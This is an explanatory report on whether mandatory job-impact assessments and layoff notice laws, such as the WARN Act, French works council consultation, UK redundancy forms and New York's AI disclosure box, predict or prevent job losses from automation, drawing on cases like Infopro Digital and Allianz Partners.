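# Do Required Job-Impact Assessments Predict or Prevent Displacement by Automation?

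## What is a job-impact assessment, and what would count as success?

A job-impact assessment sets out, before a decision takes effect, how many jobs it will remove, change or create, and which ones. Employers usually write one because a law or a collective agreement requires it. An American company planning a mass layoff must tell its workers the date and the number of people who will lose their jobs. A French company must consult its staff's elected representatives on a reorganisation and wait for their opinion. Governments also write assessments of their own laws and programmes.

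Such duties go back decades, and artificial intelligence has prompted new ones. At least seven American states considered bills in 2026 that would make employers disclose job losses or hiring disruption from AI or automation, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York and Connecticut have added questions about AI to the layoff notices that larger employers already file, and that California will do so from July 2027. Supporters of these rules want warning of job losses, and many also want fewer losses, but a rule can achieve either goal without the other.

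### One publisher, three decisions

Infopro Digital publishes French trade magazines, including *L'Usine nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*. To replace its copy editors with AI, it had to choose a tool, deploy it and cut the jobs, and French law treats each decision differently.

While Infopro was choosing its AI software, it tested the software on dozens of articles with a small team that included no journalist, according to Bouvines (2026), *A Infopro, l’IA serait génératrice de chômage*, which relies on a union delegate at the company. When staff representatives asked about rumours of an AI tool, management answered that it was only an improved Word. The law gives representatives little power at this stage. *L’IA suspendue*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a French employer must consult its works council (the *comité social et économique*, an elected body representing employees) about new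 technology only if the technology changes working conditions, and a company can argue that an experiment changes nothing. But on 14 February 2025 a court in Nanterre treated a pilot as deployment because the employer had rolled out some of the tools months earlier, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*.

According to the journalists' union SNJ, Infopro's management refused to consult its works councils about deploying generative AI, arguing that the technology was not new and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work. In July 2025 a court in Créteil sided with the works councils of two subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur. It ordered the company to switch the tools off until the consultation ended, with a penalty of 1,000 euros for each day it failed to comply. Another journalists' union, SNJ-CGT (2025), reports that experts then studied the project for two months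 and that both works councils had given unfavourable opinions by December. These opinions do not bind the employer.

In spring 2026 Infopro announced that it would cut all 19 of its copy-editing posts. Days later it opened a job-protection plan, which French employers with 50 or more staff must do when they make at least ten people redundant within 30 days. Only then did staff representatives see a first demonstration of the software, which was still being tested. The works councils now had a right to expert advice on the job cuts themselves, but the experts at Groupe Moniteur could not finish their reports because management had withheld documents, according to SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026). The regional labour authority told the company to revise its plan. On 15 September a court suspended eight job cuts at Gisi, according to Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026).

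Most of this would not apply in the United States. The federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but only when at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs at one site (Krolikowski and Lunsford 2022, *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*). The Act would not require a publisher to notify anyone before choosing the tool, deploying it and dismissing all 19 copy editors.

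### The ladder of duties

Legal duties of this kind differ in how much they demand of the employer. From weakest to strongest:

| Duty | What the employer must do | Example | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards | Tell the state what happened to jobs | New York's bill on annual AI reports | The end of the year |
| Give notice | Tell workers or the state a fixed time ahead | The WARN Act's 60 days | A large layoff |
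| Inform | Give worker representatives information about its plans | European Union rules on telling representatives how the business is likely to develop | No single event |
| Consult | Give information and consider the representatives' opinion before deciding | French works councils' opinions on new tools | Technology that changes working conditions |
| Negotiate | Bargain over the plan | Allianz Partners' talks with its works councils | Planned job cuts |
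| Need consent | Wait for agreement before acting | German works councils' say over software able to monitor staff | The introduction of the software |

New York's reporting bill has passed both chambers, and the governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, according to the National Law Review.

The trigger, in the last column, matters as much as the first column. It is the event and size threshold that bring a duty into force, and for most of these laws the event is a layoff. Under California's new law, which is typical, an employer whose mass layoff results wholly or substantially from automation will have to list in its notice the job functions that the technology will take over, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). A company that installs the same technology without laying anyone off does not have to give notice. Until now, employers did not have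 to identify AI-driven job cuts, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The law leaves the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* by the employment law firm Littler.

An assessment triggered by layoffs comes late, when the employer knows roughly how many people will go, so the figure should be fairly accurate, but little is left to discuss except the terms. An assessment triggered by new technology comes while the plan can still change, but that is also when the employer knows least about the effect on jobs, or finds it easiest to deny one. In 2025, for example, Infopro's position was that generative AI would not affect jobs, and within a year the company planned to remove 19 posts. That forecast may have been less wrong than it seems. The tools before the Créteil court polished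 style, transcribed recordings and summarised text, while the one that staff saw in 2026 corrected and rewrote articles and highlighted facts for checking. If these were different products, management was perhaps right about the earlier tools but said nothing about what would follow them.

Technology is also harder to define than a layoff. An employer can count whether it has reached 50 dismissals, but deciding whether a chatbot changes working conditions can take a judge. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* discusses a February 2026 decision in which a Paris court found that Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 did not require consultation at one employer.

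### What counts as displacement

Displacement is the loss of work that occurs when a technology takes over workers' tasks. It takes the form of layoffs, shorter hours, or jobs that employers don't refill when people leave. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded businesses, to estimate each year how many workers AI had displaced or put on shorter hours, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it.

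Few rules cover hiring that stops because of automation. An early version of the California bill required employers to notify the state when this happened, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. This is a large gap, because attrition (not replacing people who leave) is often the easiest way to reduce a workforce. For instance, *La Banque fait des économies...les salariés en paient le prix !*, by the union writer Herriberry (2026), reports that the French bank Société Générale lists both artificial intelligence and a smaller workforce through natural attrition among the means of its 2029 savings plan.

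The forms also overlap. Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, confirmed in July 2026 that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions as it adopts AI. It expects to do so through severance agreements, early retirement and similar arrangements (Claims Journal, *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*, 2026). A count of compulsory dismissals might therefore be close to zero even though well over a thousand jobs would disappear.

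### Testing a prediction

An assessment can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so the test of its predictions has five parts: coverage, precision, size, cause and lead time.

Coverage is the share of actual job losses that employers announced, and precision is the share of announced losses that happen. Suppose employers in a region announce 400 job cuts from automation and carry out 300 of them, while automation removes 2,000 jobs there in total. Coverage is 15 per cent (300 of 2,000) and precision is 75 per cent (300 of 400). Judging a rule requires both figures, because employers who announced every conceivable cut would have perfect coverage but very low precision.

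Coverage can be very low. Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that WARN notices account for about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 17 million layoffs and discharges that American private employers make each year. Even that figure assumes that every announced layoff goes ahead, which the law does not require. Much of the shortfall comes from the law's thresholds, not from bad forecasting or evasion. An employer who dismisses 19 people without announcing it may be complying fully.

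Size is the gap between the number of jobs announced and the number lost. The two numbers must refer to the same place and period, which is less common than one would expect. *Allianz Partners, Internal restructuring in World* (2025), an entry in the register of large restructurings kept by the European Union agency Eurofound, lists 1,500 to 1,800 job cuts worldwide, with an end date of 25 May 2027. Claims Journal's report of the chief executive's statement gives the same range for Europe alone. Anyone who checks the forecast in the summer of 2027 will have to decide whether to count job losses worldwide or only in Europe. According to the register, the company had about 14,000 call-centre staff, so the plan would remove between 11 and 13 per cent of them.

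The cause of a job loss is the hardest part to verify. Attribution, the claim that a technology caused a job loss, usually comes from the employer, who may have several reasons for the cut. Infopro justified its plan by both technological change and falling print runs, according to SNJ-CGT (2026). Its workforce had already shrunk from 500 to under 300 in 13 years, by the union delegate's count. Some of the 19 posts might therefore have been cut without AI, so a forecast of 19 losses to AI could get the number right but the cause wrong.

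Lead time is the interval between the announcement and the job loss. Before 2020, almost two-thirds of the WARN notices that Krolikowski and Lunsford collected gave 40 to 80 days' notice. During 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic caught employers unprepared, the great majority gave almost no notice. The Allianz Partners entry lists an end date 18 months after the announcement, but it dates the start of the job losses to the day of the announcement, so the first people to leave may have had far less warning than the last. Longer lead times are more useful to workers, but they make accurate prediction harder because more can change before the job losses.

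### Prevention and softening

A rule prevents displacement if fewer jobs disappear than would have without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so a study has to compare employers it covers with similar employers it does not. Researchers might use firms just above and just below the size threshold at which a rule applies, or track employment in two regions before and after one of them adopts a rule. If firms under the rule lose 8 per cent of their jobs and similar firms outside it lose 10 per cent, the rule has prevented a fifth of the losses, even though employment fell in both groups.

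The comparison can still mislead. Employers may cut 49 jobs to stay under a threshold of 50. Strong works councils tend to be in large, established companies, which might have treated their staff differently anyway. And a rule that makes dismissals expensive may lead firms to hire fewer people, so a study that counts only layoffs would overstate the rule's benefit to total employment.

Without a comparison group, the public record shows very little about whether consultation saves jobs. In late 2025, German newspapers reported that 1,500 to 1,800 jobs were at risk at Allianz Partners, according to *Nearly 2000 jobs at risk*, an article on the technology news site heise. The company would neither confirm nor deny the figure, and confidential talks with works councils had begun. In July 2026, after what the chief executive described as six months of negotiation, the company confirmed the same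 range. The talks seem to have left the total unchanged, but outsiders don't know what figure management would have chosen if there had been no works councils, and management may have had them in mind when it set the first figure.

The negotiations probably did affect how people leave. Softening means that the job still goes but the worker fares better, through severance pay, early retirement, retraining, or help moving to another job. This is a real benefit, which studies can measure in earnings or weeks without work, but it is different from preventing the job loss. A 62-year-old may be happy with an early-retirement package, but the company still won't hire a 25-year-old to fill the post.

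When a company redeploys workers, the displacement a study reports depends on whether it counts posts or people. Infopro offered other work to 12 of its 19 copy editors, and five of those offers were for newly created posts as edition editors. If the other seven offers were for existing vacancies, the plan removes a net 14 jobs, puts seven people out of work, and moves 12 into different jobs. Researchers should state which they are counting.

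### Forecasts that change the outcome

An assessment that helps prevent job losses can score worse as a prediction. Suppose a company tells its works council that a new system will remove 100 jobs. The council proposes retraining, management accepts, and only 60 jobs go. The forecast was 40 too high, and its precision was 60 per cent. Yet it may have been exactly right about what would have happened without the intervention. Scoring forecasts only against outcomes would rank this employer below one that forecast 100 losses, ignored its works council and dismissed 100 people.

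An overestimate doesn't prove success either. An employer who expects to bargain has reason to start with a high estimate, so a fall from 100 to 60 may only bring the figure back to what management wanted all along. An announcement can also help a forecast come true, because staff who hear that their department is closing may leave early.

The simplest way to reduce the problem is to forecast the losses expected if the employer carries out the plan as written, and to keep the original forecast when revisions arrive. Krolikowski and Lunsford sensibly discard revised layoff notices, because they want a timely indicator and would otherwise count the same workers twice. But a study of forecasting needs both the original and the revisions, along with the reason for each change. If the eight job cuts at Gisi never happen, the forecast will have been wrong because of a court order, not because anyone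 misjudged what the software can do.

Comparing employers who must only give notice with similar employers who must also consult is better than scoring only the plans that nobody altered. Scoring only unaltered plans would tilt the sample towards workplaces where the representatives were too weak to change anything, or where the cuts were so plainly unavoidable that nobody tried. If the notice-only group carries out 90 per cent of its announced cuts and the consulting group 70 per cent, ordinary forecasting error and changes in business conditions should account for about 10 points of the shortfall in both. The other 20 points in the consulting group are a rough estimate of what consultation changed. They are an upper limit if the consulting employers inflated their opening figures, which researchers can check by seeing whether those employers' first estimates are higher than those of comparable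 firms with nobody to bargain with.

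## Do layoff notices predict job losses, and do they help workers?

A pure notice law requires employers to announce the date and number of layoffs but not to discuss them, so any benefit has to come from the warning itself. The United States has had such a law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, since 1989, and researchers have compared its notices with records of unemployment, payrolls and re-employment.

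Members of Congress introduced the first bills on the subject in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions* describes notice as a compromise among options that included limiting an employer's right to close large plants. The WARN Act became law in 1988 without President Reagan's signature and has changed little since. It gives workers time to look for other jobs or retrain, but it does not restrict layoffs.

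### Who must give notice

The Act applies to private employers with at least 100 workers, not counting anyone who has worked fewer than six of the past 12 months or who averages under 20 hours a week.

An employer must give notice if it is closing a site and 50 or more full-time workers there will lose their jobs. If the site is staying open, the employer must give notice when 500 or more will lose their jobs, or when 50 to 499 will and they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. A plant with 1,200 workers can therefore dismiss 390 of them without notice, while a plant with 150 workers must give notice before it dismisses 60.

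Layoffs within 90 days of each other can count together towards the Act's thresholds. A company with 150 staff that dismisses 20 people three times in that period must give them notice, unless it can show in court that the three cuts had separate causes. The Act also applies when an employer cuts the hours of 50 or more people by over half for six months, so it covers one form of displacement other than dismissal. Workers don't count towards the thresholds if the employer offers them a transfer within commuting distance.

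At least 60 days before the first job ends, the employer must write to the workers or their union, the local mayor or equivalent, and the state's dislocated worker unit, an office that arranges job-search help and retraining. The notice gives the site, the expected date and the number of jobs. Federal law doesn't require employers to give the reason for the cut. Some states ask for it, and New York now asks about AI.

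Three exceptions allow shorter notice. The first is for a company trying to raise money or win business to avoid a closure, if it reasonably fears that a notice would scare off the lender or customer. The second is for sudden events the employer could not have foreseen, such as the cancellation of a major order. The third is for natural disasters. The employer must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice is late.

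An employer that breaks the law owes each worker back pay and benefits for every day of missing notice, up to 60 days. No agency enforces this, so workers have to sue. Courts disagree about how to count the days. Most that have ruled on this count only working days, so a worker who got no notice is owed about 42 days' pay rather than 60.

Some states have stricter rules. New York has required 90 days' notice since February 2009, and its law also covers smaller firms and smaller layoffs. California, Iowa and Vermont have dropped the one-third rule.

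### Notices as an economic indicator

To find out whether a rise in layoff notices comes before a rise in job losses across the economy, Krolikowski and Lunsford collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states, some dating back to 1990. The notices covered more than eight million workers.

They began with monthly figures for 28 states and tested whether the number of workers notified in the previous two months helped to predict new claims for unemployment insurance, the unemployment rate and private employment, after allowing for recent trends in all three. When 1,000 more workers received notice, new claims rose by about 270 the following month, which is small beside a state's monthly average of about 10,000. The effect on the unemployment rate was tiny. But employment growth slowed by about 2,100 jobs over two months, which is large when the average state adds about 2,600 jobs a month. Because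 that is more than twice the number of workers in the additional notices, much of the loss must have occurred at employers that had filed nothing, so the notices were a sign of wider job losses.

Next they built a national index. They couldn't simply add up the states, because the records begin in different years and some states publish months after others. Instead they used a dynamic factor model, which splits each state's figure into a national part and a local part:

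z = λf + e

Here z is the state's standardised number of notified workers in a given month, f is the national factor that all the states share, λ is how strongly this state follows it, and e is local noise. The model estimates f from whichever states have reported. The resulting index correlated at 0.81 with layoffs at establishments with 50 or more workers, but at only 0.38 with layoffs at smaller ones. In the 2008 recession, notices jumped in October, two months before layoffs jumped in the government's survey.

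The hardest test was forecasting. For each month from 2008 to 2019, Krolikowski and Lunsford forecast the unemployment rate up to a year ahead, with and without the notices, using roughly the data available at the time. In their main model the notices made almost no difference for the first three months. After that they helped a little, reducing the typical error by 5 per cent at nine to eleven months ahead. At ten months, this was a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points from a typical error of 1.13 points. Krolikowski and Lunsford call the improvement modest, and the test period contained only one recession. Their 2024 journal article also reports better forecasts of private employment.

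Although the law requires only 60 days' notice, layoff notices help most with forecasts for nine months ahead. This is probably because layoffs push up unemployment gradually, and a rise in notices marks the start of that process.

### Why a good index can contain bad forecasts

Layoff notices cover 1.5 per cent of all private layoffs and only about 10 per cent of workers in mass layoffs. An index built from them can still be useful because it only has to rise and fall with total layoffs. *WARNing* (2025), by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, puts the share of layoffs covered between 1 and 6 per cent, with the peak in 2020. Because the share varies, a forecaster can't get the total by multiplying notices by a fixed number. But notices and total layoffs rise together in a recession, because it hits the firms that file and the firms that don't at about the same time.

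Errors in individual notices can also offset one another, as when one plant announces 200 cuts and makes 120 while another announces 100 and makes 150. If every employer announced twice as many cuts as it made, the index would still rise and fall in the same pattern. An index could therefore forecast unemployment well even if every notice in it were wrong.

Layoff notices predict job losses only when there are many of them. On 1 January 2003 United Airlines filed two notices covering almost 20,000 workers in the Chicago area, about twelve times the number covered in Illinois in an average month. The filings made the state's figures jump but gave no information about other employers there.

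The index also predicts job losses only while the same forces drive both the notices and other layoffs, as they do in recessions. Automation might not drive both if it mostly removes jobs a few at a time, at small firms or through attrition. Unemployment could then rise without much change in the notices, and the index's past accuracy would be a poor guide to its future accuracy.

### What a notice reveals about one employer

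The best evidence on individual employers is an audit by Congress's investigative office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) started from 8,350 mass layoffs and plant closures in 2001 that federal statisticians had identified from unemployment claims. The claims data don't measure the Act's criteria directly, so the results are estimates.

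About 24 per cent of these events appeared to fall under the Act, including 82 per cent of the closures but only 13 per cent of the layoffs at sites that stayed open. The main reason for the difference was the one-third rule, which exempted layoffs in which about 415,000 people lost their jobs. Exemptions were not limited to one recession year, since GAO's *Dislocated Workers* had found that 64 per cent of 1990 layoffs affecting 50 or more people at firms with at least 100 workers were exempt.

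Where the Act applied, employers gave notice in only 36 per cent of cases (717 out of 1,974), which is about 9 per cent of all the large layoffs and closures that year. The absence of a notice is therefore almost no reassurance to a worker who wonders whether a big cut is coming. Suppose one large employer in 20 will make such a cut in the next two months. The risk at any one of them is 5 per cent without other information, and still about 4.6 per cent if it has given no notice. Employers also filed some notices for events that the Act didn't cover, so the real share with notice was higher than 9 per cent, but doubling it would only bring the risk down to 4.1 per cent.

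Some, but probably not all, of the missing notices were violations. Employers and worker representatives told GAO that companies sometimes pay workers instead of giving notice, or ask them to sign away their right to it, often in exchange for severance pay. Lawyers described employers who spread layoffs over several months to stay below the thresholds. Other employers were confused by the rules. In a sample of notices, 68 per cent gave the full 60 days, 25 per cent gave less, and 7 per cent came after the layoff.

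Many employers also gave notice when they didn't have to. GAO counted 5,349 notices in 2001 but only 1,974 events that seemed to require one. In Krolikowski and Lunsford's data, about 40 per cent of notices covered fewer than 50 expected layoffs. Some of these came from states with lower thresholds, and some from employers who weren't sure of the rules and filed to be safe.

### Notices that employers don't carry out

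Layoff notices are sometimes exactly right. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator* opens with the General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio. Three months before the plant closed on 8 March 2019, the company gave notice that it expected to lay off about 1,600 workers in March. It had already decided on the layoffs when it gave notice, so it only had to predict their timing.

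Other cases are harder to check. Krolikowski and Lunsford looked for press reports of the mass layoffs that Ohio employers had announced in 2018 and found none for many of them. Those layoffs may never have happened, or may have gone unreported.

A better method is to compare layoff notices with employment records. Fallick, Foote and colleagues (2024), in a set of preliminary slides titled *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes*, matched notices from Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas to confidential Census Bureau records of monthly employment. They kept only the first notice at each establishment, and only if it came before the layoff and covered at least 50 workers. They then divided the largest fall in employment over the next six months by the number of layoffs announced. If a plant with 500 workers announces 100 layoffs and its employment drops as low as 440,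 the ratio is 0.6.

The slides conclude that many notices are "unrealized", but the ratio is a rough measure. It comes out too low if the plant was hiring in another department or spread the cuts over a year. It comes out too high if people left voluntarily or if the lowest month was a seasonal dip. The slides also mark "~40%" on a chart of the ratios without explaining the figure, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of announced cuts that never happened.

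An employer might not follow through on a notice because orders recover, a buyer appears, or enough people resign. Some employers may also announce more layoffs than they expect to make, because workers can sue over too little notice but not over an unnecessary one. Krolikowski and Lunsford doubt that this is common. A notice signals that the company may be in trouble, and the staff most likely to leave are those other employers most want to hire.

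Employers are legally expected to announce job cuts they have decided on, not ones that might happen. Before the automatic federal spending cuts scheduled for January 2013, officials discouraged government contractors from issuing notices because nobody knew which contracts would be affected. Automation often creates similar uncertainty. A company that thinks new software might eliminate some jobs next year, but hasn't decided which, has nothing definite to put in a notice.

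### Proposed and confirmed redundancies in the United Kingdom

British employers must file a form called HR1 when they propose to dismiss 20 or more people at one establishment within 90 days. The form is due at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if 100 or more people may go, and employers consult staff during the same period. The Office for National Statistics compared these forms with a household survey that asks people whether they have recently been made redundant. As in the United States, the forms peaked earlier than the survey and showed lower numbers.

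Dividing one series by the other wouldn't show the share of proposals that go ahead, because the survey includes people who worked for small firms. Employers also file the forms when they plan to change contracts or transfer staff, and the ONS has to filter those cases out.

Northern Ireland offers a better test, because employers there have to report both the redundancies they propose and the ones they later confirm. The Department for the Economy's *Redundancy background information* recommends the confirmed total as the better guide to real job losses. The Department for the Economy's *Labour market statistics April 2026* (2026) and a release three months later by the statistics agency NISRA (2026) give both totals for four overlapping years:

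| Twelve months to | Proposed | Confirmed | Confirmed as a share of proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3,060 | 1,780 | 58% |
| June 2025 | 3,030 | 2,170 | 72% |
| March 2026 | 2,910 | 2,370 | 81% |
| June 2026 | 2,860 | 1,670 | 58% |

The share ranges from 58 to 81 per cent depending on which twelve months are counted, even though the number of proposals hardly changes. Employers confirmed about 700 more redundancies in spring 2025 than in spring 2026, so proposals look much more accurate in any year that includes the earlier spring. Some of those confirmations must belong to proposals made before the twelve months began. Pooling two years reduces the problem. Over the two years to March 2026, employers confirmed 70 per cent of what they had proposed, and over the two years to June 2026, 65 per cent.

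In one small economy, roughly a third of announced redundancies were never confirmed, but some of those jobs may still have been lost. The confirmed total leaves out temporary staff and others who don't qualify for a redundancy package. It would also miss someone who took another job after the announcement, even if the employer never refilled the post. The confirmed share, 65 to 70 per cent, is therefore probably a low estimate of the share of announced job losses that took place.

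Forecasters and journalists often rely only on the British forms. Personnel Today reported 261,223 potential redundancies in the year to February 2025 and warned that a notification may lead to no dismissals. HRreview's *Redundancies rise as 327,000 job losses forecast for 2026* (2026) counts 315,605 jobs for the calendar year 2025. If British employers confirmed redundancies at the Northern Irish rate, the 2025 count would lead to between 205,000 and 220,000 confirmed redundancies. The true rate in Britain could easily be different.

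The forms have also been used to forecast total job losses. In September 2020 the Institute for Employment Studies' *On Notice* (2020) found notifications running at more than double the level of the 2008–09 recession. It combined them with past survey estimates of redundancies to forecast around 450,000 job losses in the following months, as Webber (2020) reported in *Autumn redundancies in the UK could exceed 450,000*. Like Krolikowski and Lunsford's use of WARN notices, this method can be accurate for the country without being accurate for any particular firm.

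Swedish employers must also announce layoffs in advance, but the main recent study of the Swedish rules, discussed below, examines how longer notice periods affect workers and firms. It doesn't measure how many announced layoffs go ahead.

### Did the law make employers give notice?

Notice can only help workers who receive it, and long written notice has become more common since the early 1990s. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) used surveys up to 2022, covering about 45,000 people who had lost their jobs. The share who had received at least 30 days' written notice jumped from about 9 per cent in 1990–91 to about 20 per cent in 1992–93, and it has stayed near that level since. An earlier analysis of the same kind, published in 1994 by the economists Addison and Blackburn, suggested that the Act had changed little. It found that long written notice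 was no more common in 1989–1991 than before, but its data ended just before the rise.

The increase appeared in every region at about the same time, which suggests a national cause. There were probably two reasons for the delay. A third of employers told GAO in the early 1990s that they were unaware of the rules or unclear about them. The law also relies on workers to sue, and there were few lawsuits until 1991, so it had little force before then.

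The 20 per cent and 1.5 per cent figures measure different groups. Of people who lost jobs because a plant closed, work was slack or the employer abolished their position, 20 per cent got a long written warning, including warnings that employers had no legal duty to give. The 1.5 per cent figure is the share of all layoffs and discharges covered by notices, and that total includes people fired for poor performance and people let go from short-term jobs. The 20 per cent figure is more relevant to someone whose job disappears, and it still means that four in five get no long written warning.

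The evidence on state laws is less consistent. The Cleveland Fed studied three large states that had extended the notice requirement to more employers or layoffs and found no clear rise in notice-giving, but its samples for single states were small. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) pooled seven states that passed laws between 2003 and 2019 and compared them with states that had none. It found that a state law raised the chance of getting more than 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to come from states that lowered the firm-size threshold. The study also dropped cases that the state law probably didn't reach, which makes an effect easier to detect.

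Changing the required length of notice had a much clearer effect. When New York raised its requirement from 60 to 90 days, the median notice in the state rose from close to 60 days to close to 90. In Illinois, where the requirement stayed at 60 days under state law, the median didn't change.

### Do workers with notice find jobs sooner?

Notice is meant to let people look for work while they are still paid, and to let the state send advisers to the workplace before they leave. Testing whether it helps is difficult because employers choose whom to warn. In Malik and Rabier's sample, workers who received notice in the seven states had been in their jobs for 6.8 years on average, compared with 5.5 years for all displaced workers there. They had also earned more, $1,026 a week compared with $886. Such workers might find work faster even without notice.

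Malik and Rabier review the older American studies, most of which faced this problem. Swaim and Podgursky (1990) used early surveys that didn't separate written notice from a worker's hunch that layoffs were coming. Studies using those surveys found mixed or modest effects on unemployment and generally none on earnings. Ruhm (1992) used a better survey and found that written notice modestly reduced joblessness, but warned that employers had given it by choice. Addison and Blackburn also doubted that the benefits were large after accounting for who received notice.

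Fallick and colleagues note in their slides that, across this work, notice helps some workers move straight to a new job but does little to shorten unemployment for the rest. That makes sense if the benefit comes from searching early, because anyone still looking when the job ends is in much the same position as someone who had no warning.

Canadian evidence is somewhat stronger because it concerns legally required notice. Friesen (1997) found that workers covered by provincial rules on group dismissals got new jobs sooner after plant closures than workers who weren't covered.

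Malik and Rabier tried to solve the selection problem for the United States. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, tenure and other differences, they found that people with more than 30 days' notice were 4.8 percentage points less likely to go through a spell without work. To get closer to cause and effect, they used the state laws as an instrumental variable, since those laws led to notice that employers hadn't chosen to give. They measured how joblessness changed when a state passed a law and attributed the change to the extra notice the law produced.

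The first version of this estimate implied that notice cut joblessness by an absurdly large 72 to 79 percentage points. The laws had changed how often employers gave notice so little that dividing by that change magnified any noise in the data. Malik and Rabier rejected the figure and used a second method, which gives more weight to workers whose notice probably depended on the law. With this method, they estimated that notice reduced joblessness by 5 to 6 points, and by about 9 points for workers with no education beyond high school. The estimated effects on later pay and the length of unemployment were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

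A reduction of about 5 points is plausible and fits the older studies. It is also almost the same as the simple comparison, which may mean that selection mattered little or that the second method didn't remove it. Two estimates from the same laws differ by a factor of more than ten, so those laws provide little evidence about the effect.

Even if the estimates are taken at face value, the typical displaced worker benefits little. If a state law gives long notice to 4 more of every 100 displaced workers, and notice spares about 6 per cent of those who get it a spell of unemployment, the law prevents about one spell for every 400 people who lose their jobs. About 85 per cent of the workers who did get long notice still spent time out of work. Revelio Labs found a similarly weak link between notice and finding a new job quickly. Each extra day of notice goes with a rise of 0.08 percentage points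 in the share of leavers who have a new job within a month of the notice, so an extra 30 days would go with a rise of about 2.4 points.

### The Swedish evidence and the cost to employers

In *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, Cederlof, Fredriksson and colleagues theorize that workers who know they are leaving look for other jobs while still employed, which helps them find a better match, but also put less effort into their current job. A longer notice period should therefore raise future output and lower current output.

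Researchers used Swedish administrative records to study the effects of layoff notice. Where the law extended the notice period, workers spent less time out of work and earned higher wages in their next jobs, probably because they had searched while still employed. To measure the cost to firms, the researchers compared revenue per worker and found that it was lower when workers had longer notice. They estimated that the overall gains exceeded the losses.

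The Swedish result is better evidence on wages than the American studies provide, but it comes from lengthening notice for workers who would have had some anyway. Notice might not have the same effect on American workers who now get none, and whose employers might respond by offering less severance.

When Swedish law required more notice, severance pay rose, because employers and workers sometimes agreed on money in place of the extra weeks. Such deals make sense when keeping a worker who is about to leave costs the firm more than the wage. GAO heard about similar payments in lieu of notice in the United States. The US Department of Labor objects to them because they undermine the help that states offer before a layoff. The worker may be no worse off, but the state gets no warning, and neither does anyone who uses notices to forecast job losses.

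American employers seem to worry more about giving layoff notices than their experience justifies. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice. Seventeen said some staff had resigned early, but only two called this a hardship. Two employers reported sabotage. Producing a notice cost less than $1,300 on average, not counting lawsuits.

### Does notice reduce the number of layoffs?

None of these studies shows that notice laws prevent job losses, and most of them couldn't. The worker surveys include only people who have already lost a job, so they leave out anyone whose job a notice law saved. The Swedish study measures what happens to workers and firms after notice is given.

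When an employer announces a layoff and then cancels it, the notice didn't necessarily prevent the layoff. A plant might announce 100 cuts because it expects to lose a contract, then win the contract and keep everyone, as it would have done without the notice. Resignations can also make it look as if a notice saved jobs. If 30 of the 100 people find other jobs before the layoff date, the employer dismisses only 70, but all 100 posts may still go.

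Sixty days' notice could save jobs by giving a union time to propose shorter hours or a town time to look for a buyer. The penalty also makes an abrupt layoff more expensive, which might persuade an employer to wait to see whether business improves. But 60 days is a short time to find a buyer, and the employer has usually decided on the layoff before it files. Employers who shrink or split a layoff to stay under the thresholds may not save anyone's job for long.

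Fallick and colleagues plan to compare workers on either side of the Act's thresholds to see whether notice improves earnings and employment. Some employers above the thresholds don't file notices and some below them do, but the method allows for that. The same payroll records could show whether establishments that had to give notice had more jobs a year or two later than similar ones that didn't. Fallick and colleagues cite 2023 research that found exposure to the Act can make firms less flexible and hold back their growth, so a plant that dismissed fewer people might also have hired fewer.

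## Do employers name AI as the cause when the law asks?

In 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers on layoff notices whether automation caused the layoff. More than 160 employers filed notices in the first year, and none blamed technology, although companies across the country were telling the public and investors that AI was cutting jobs.

### The New York box

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025, and it drew two objections within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) noted that employers might be reluctant to admit that technology had eliminated jobs. Even willing employers might find AI-related layoffs hard to identify, according to Maurer's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* (2025).

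In March 2025, New York's Department of Labor added a box for "technological innovation or automation" to its WARN notice form. An employer who ticks it must then select the technology, such as AI or robotics (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

After almost a year, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and no employer had ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. All three had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), though that does not mean they blamed these layoffs on AI.

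As of mid-May 2026, employers still had not cited AI in any notice, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a move. Later evidence is thinner. Giella wrote on 3 December 2026 that no notice had cited AI, but she was describing "the year since" the change, so she may have been repeating the spring result. If an employer has ticked the AI box since May, the press does not seem to have reported it.

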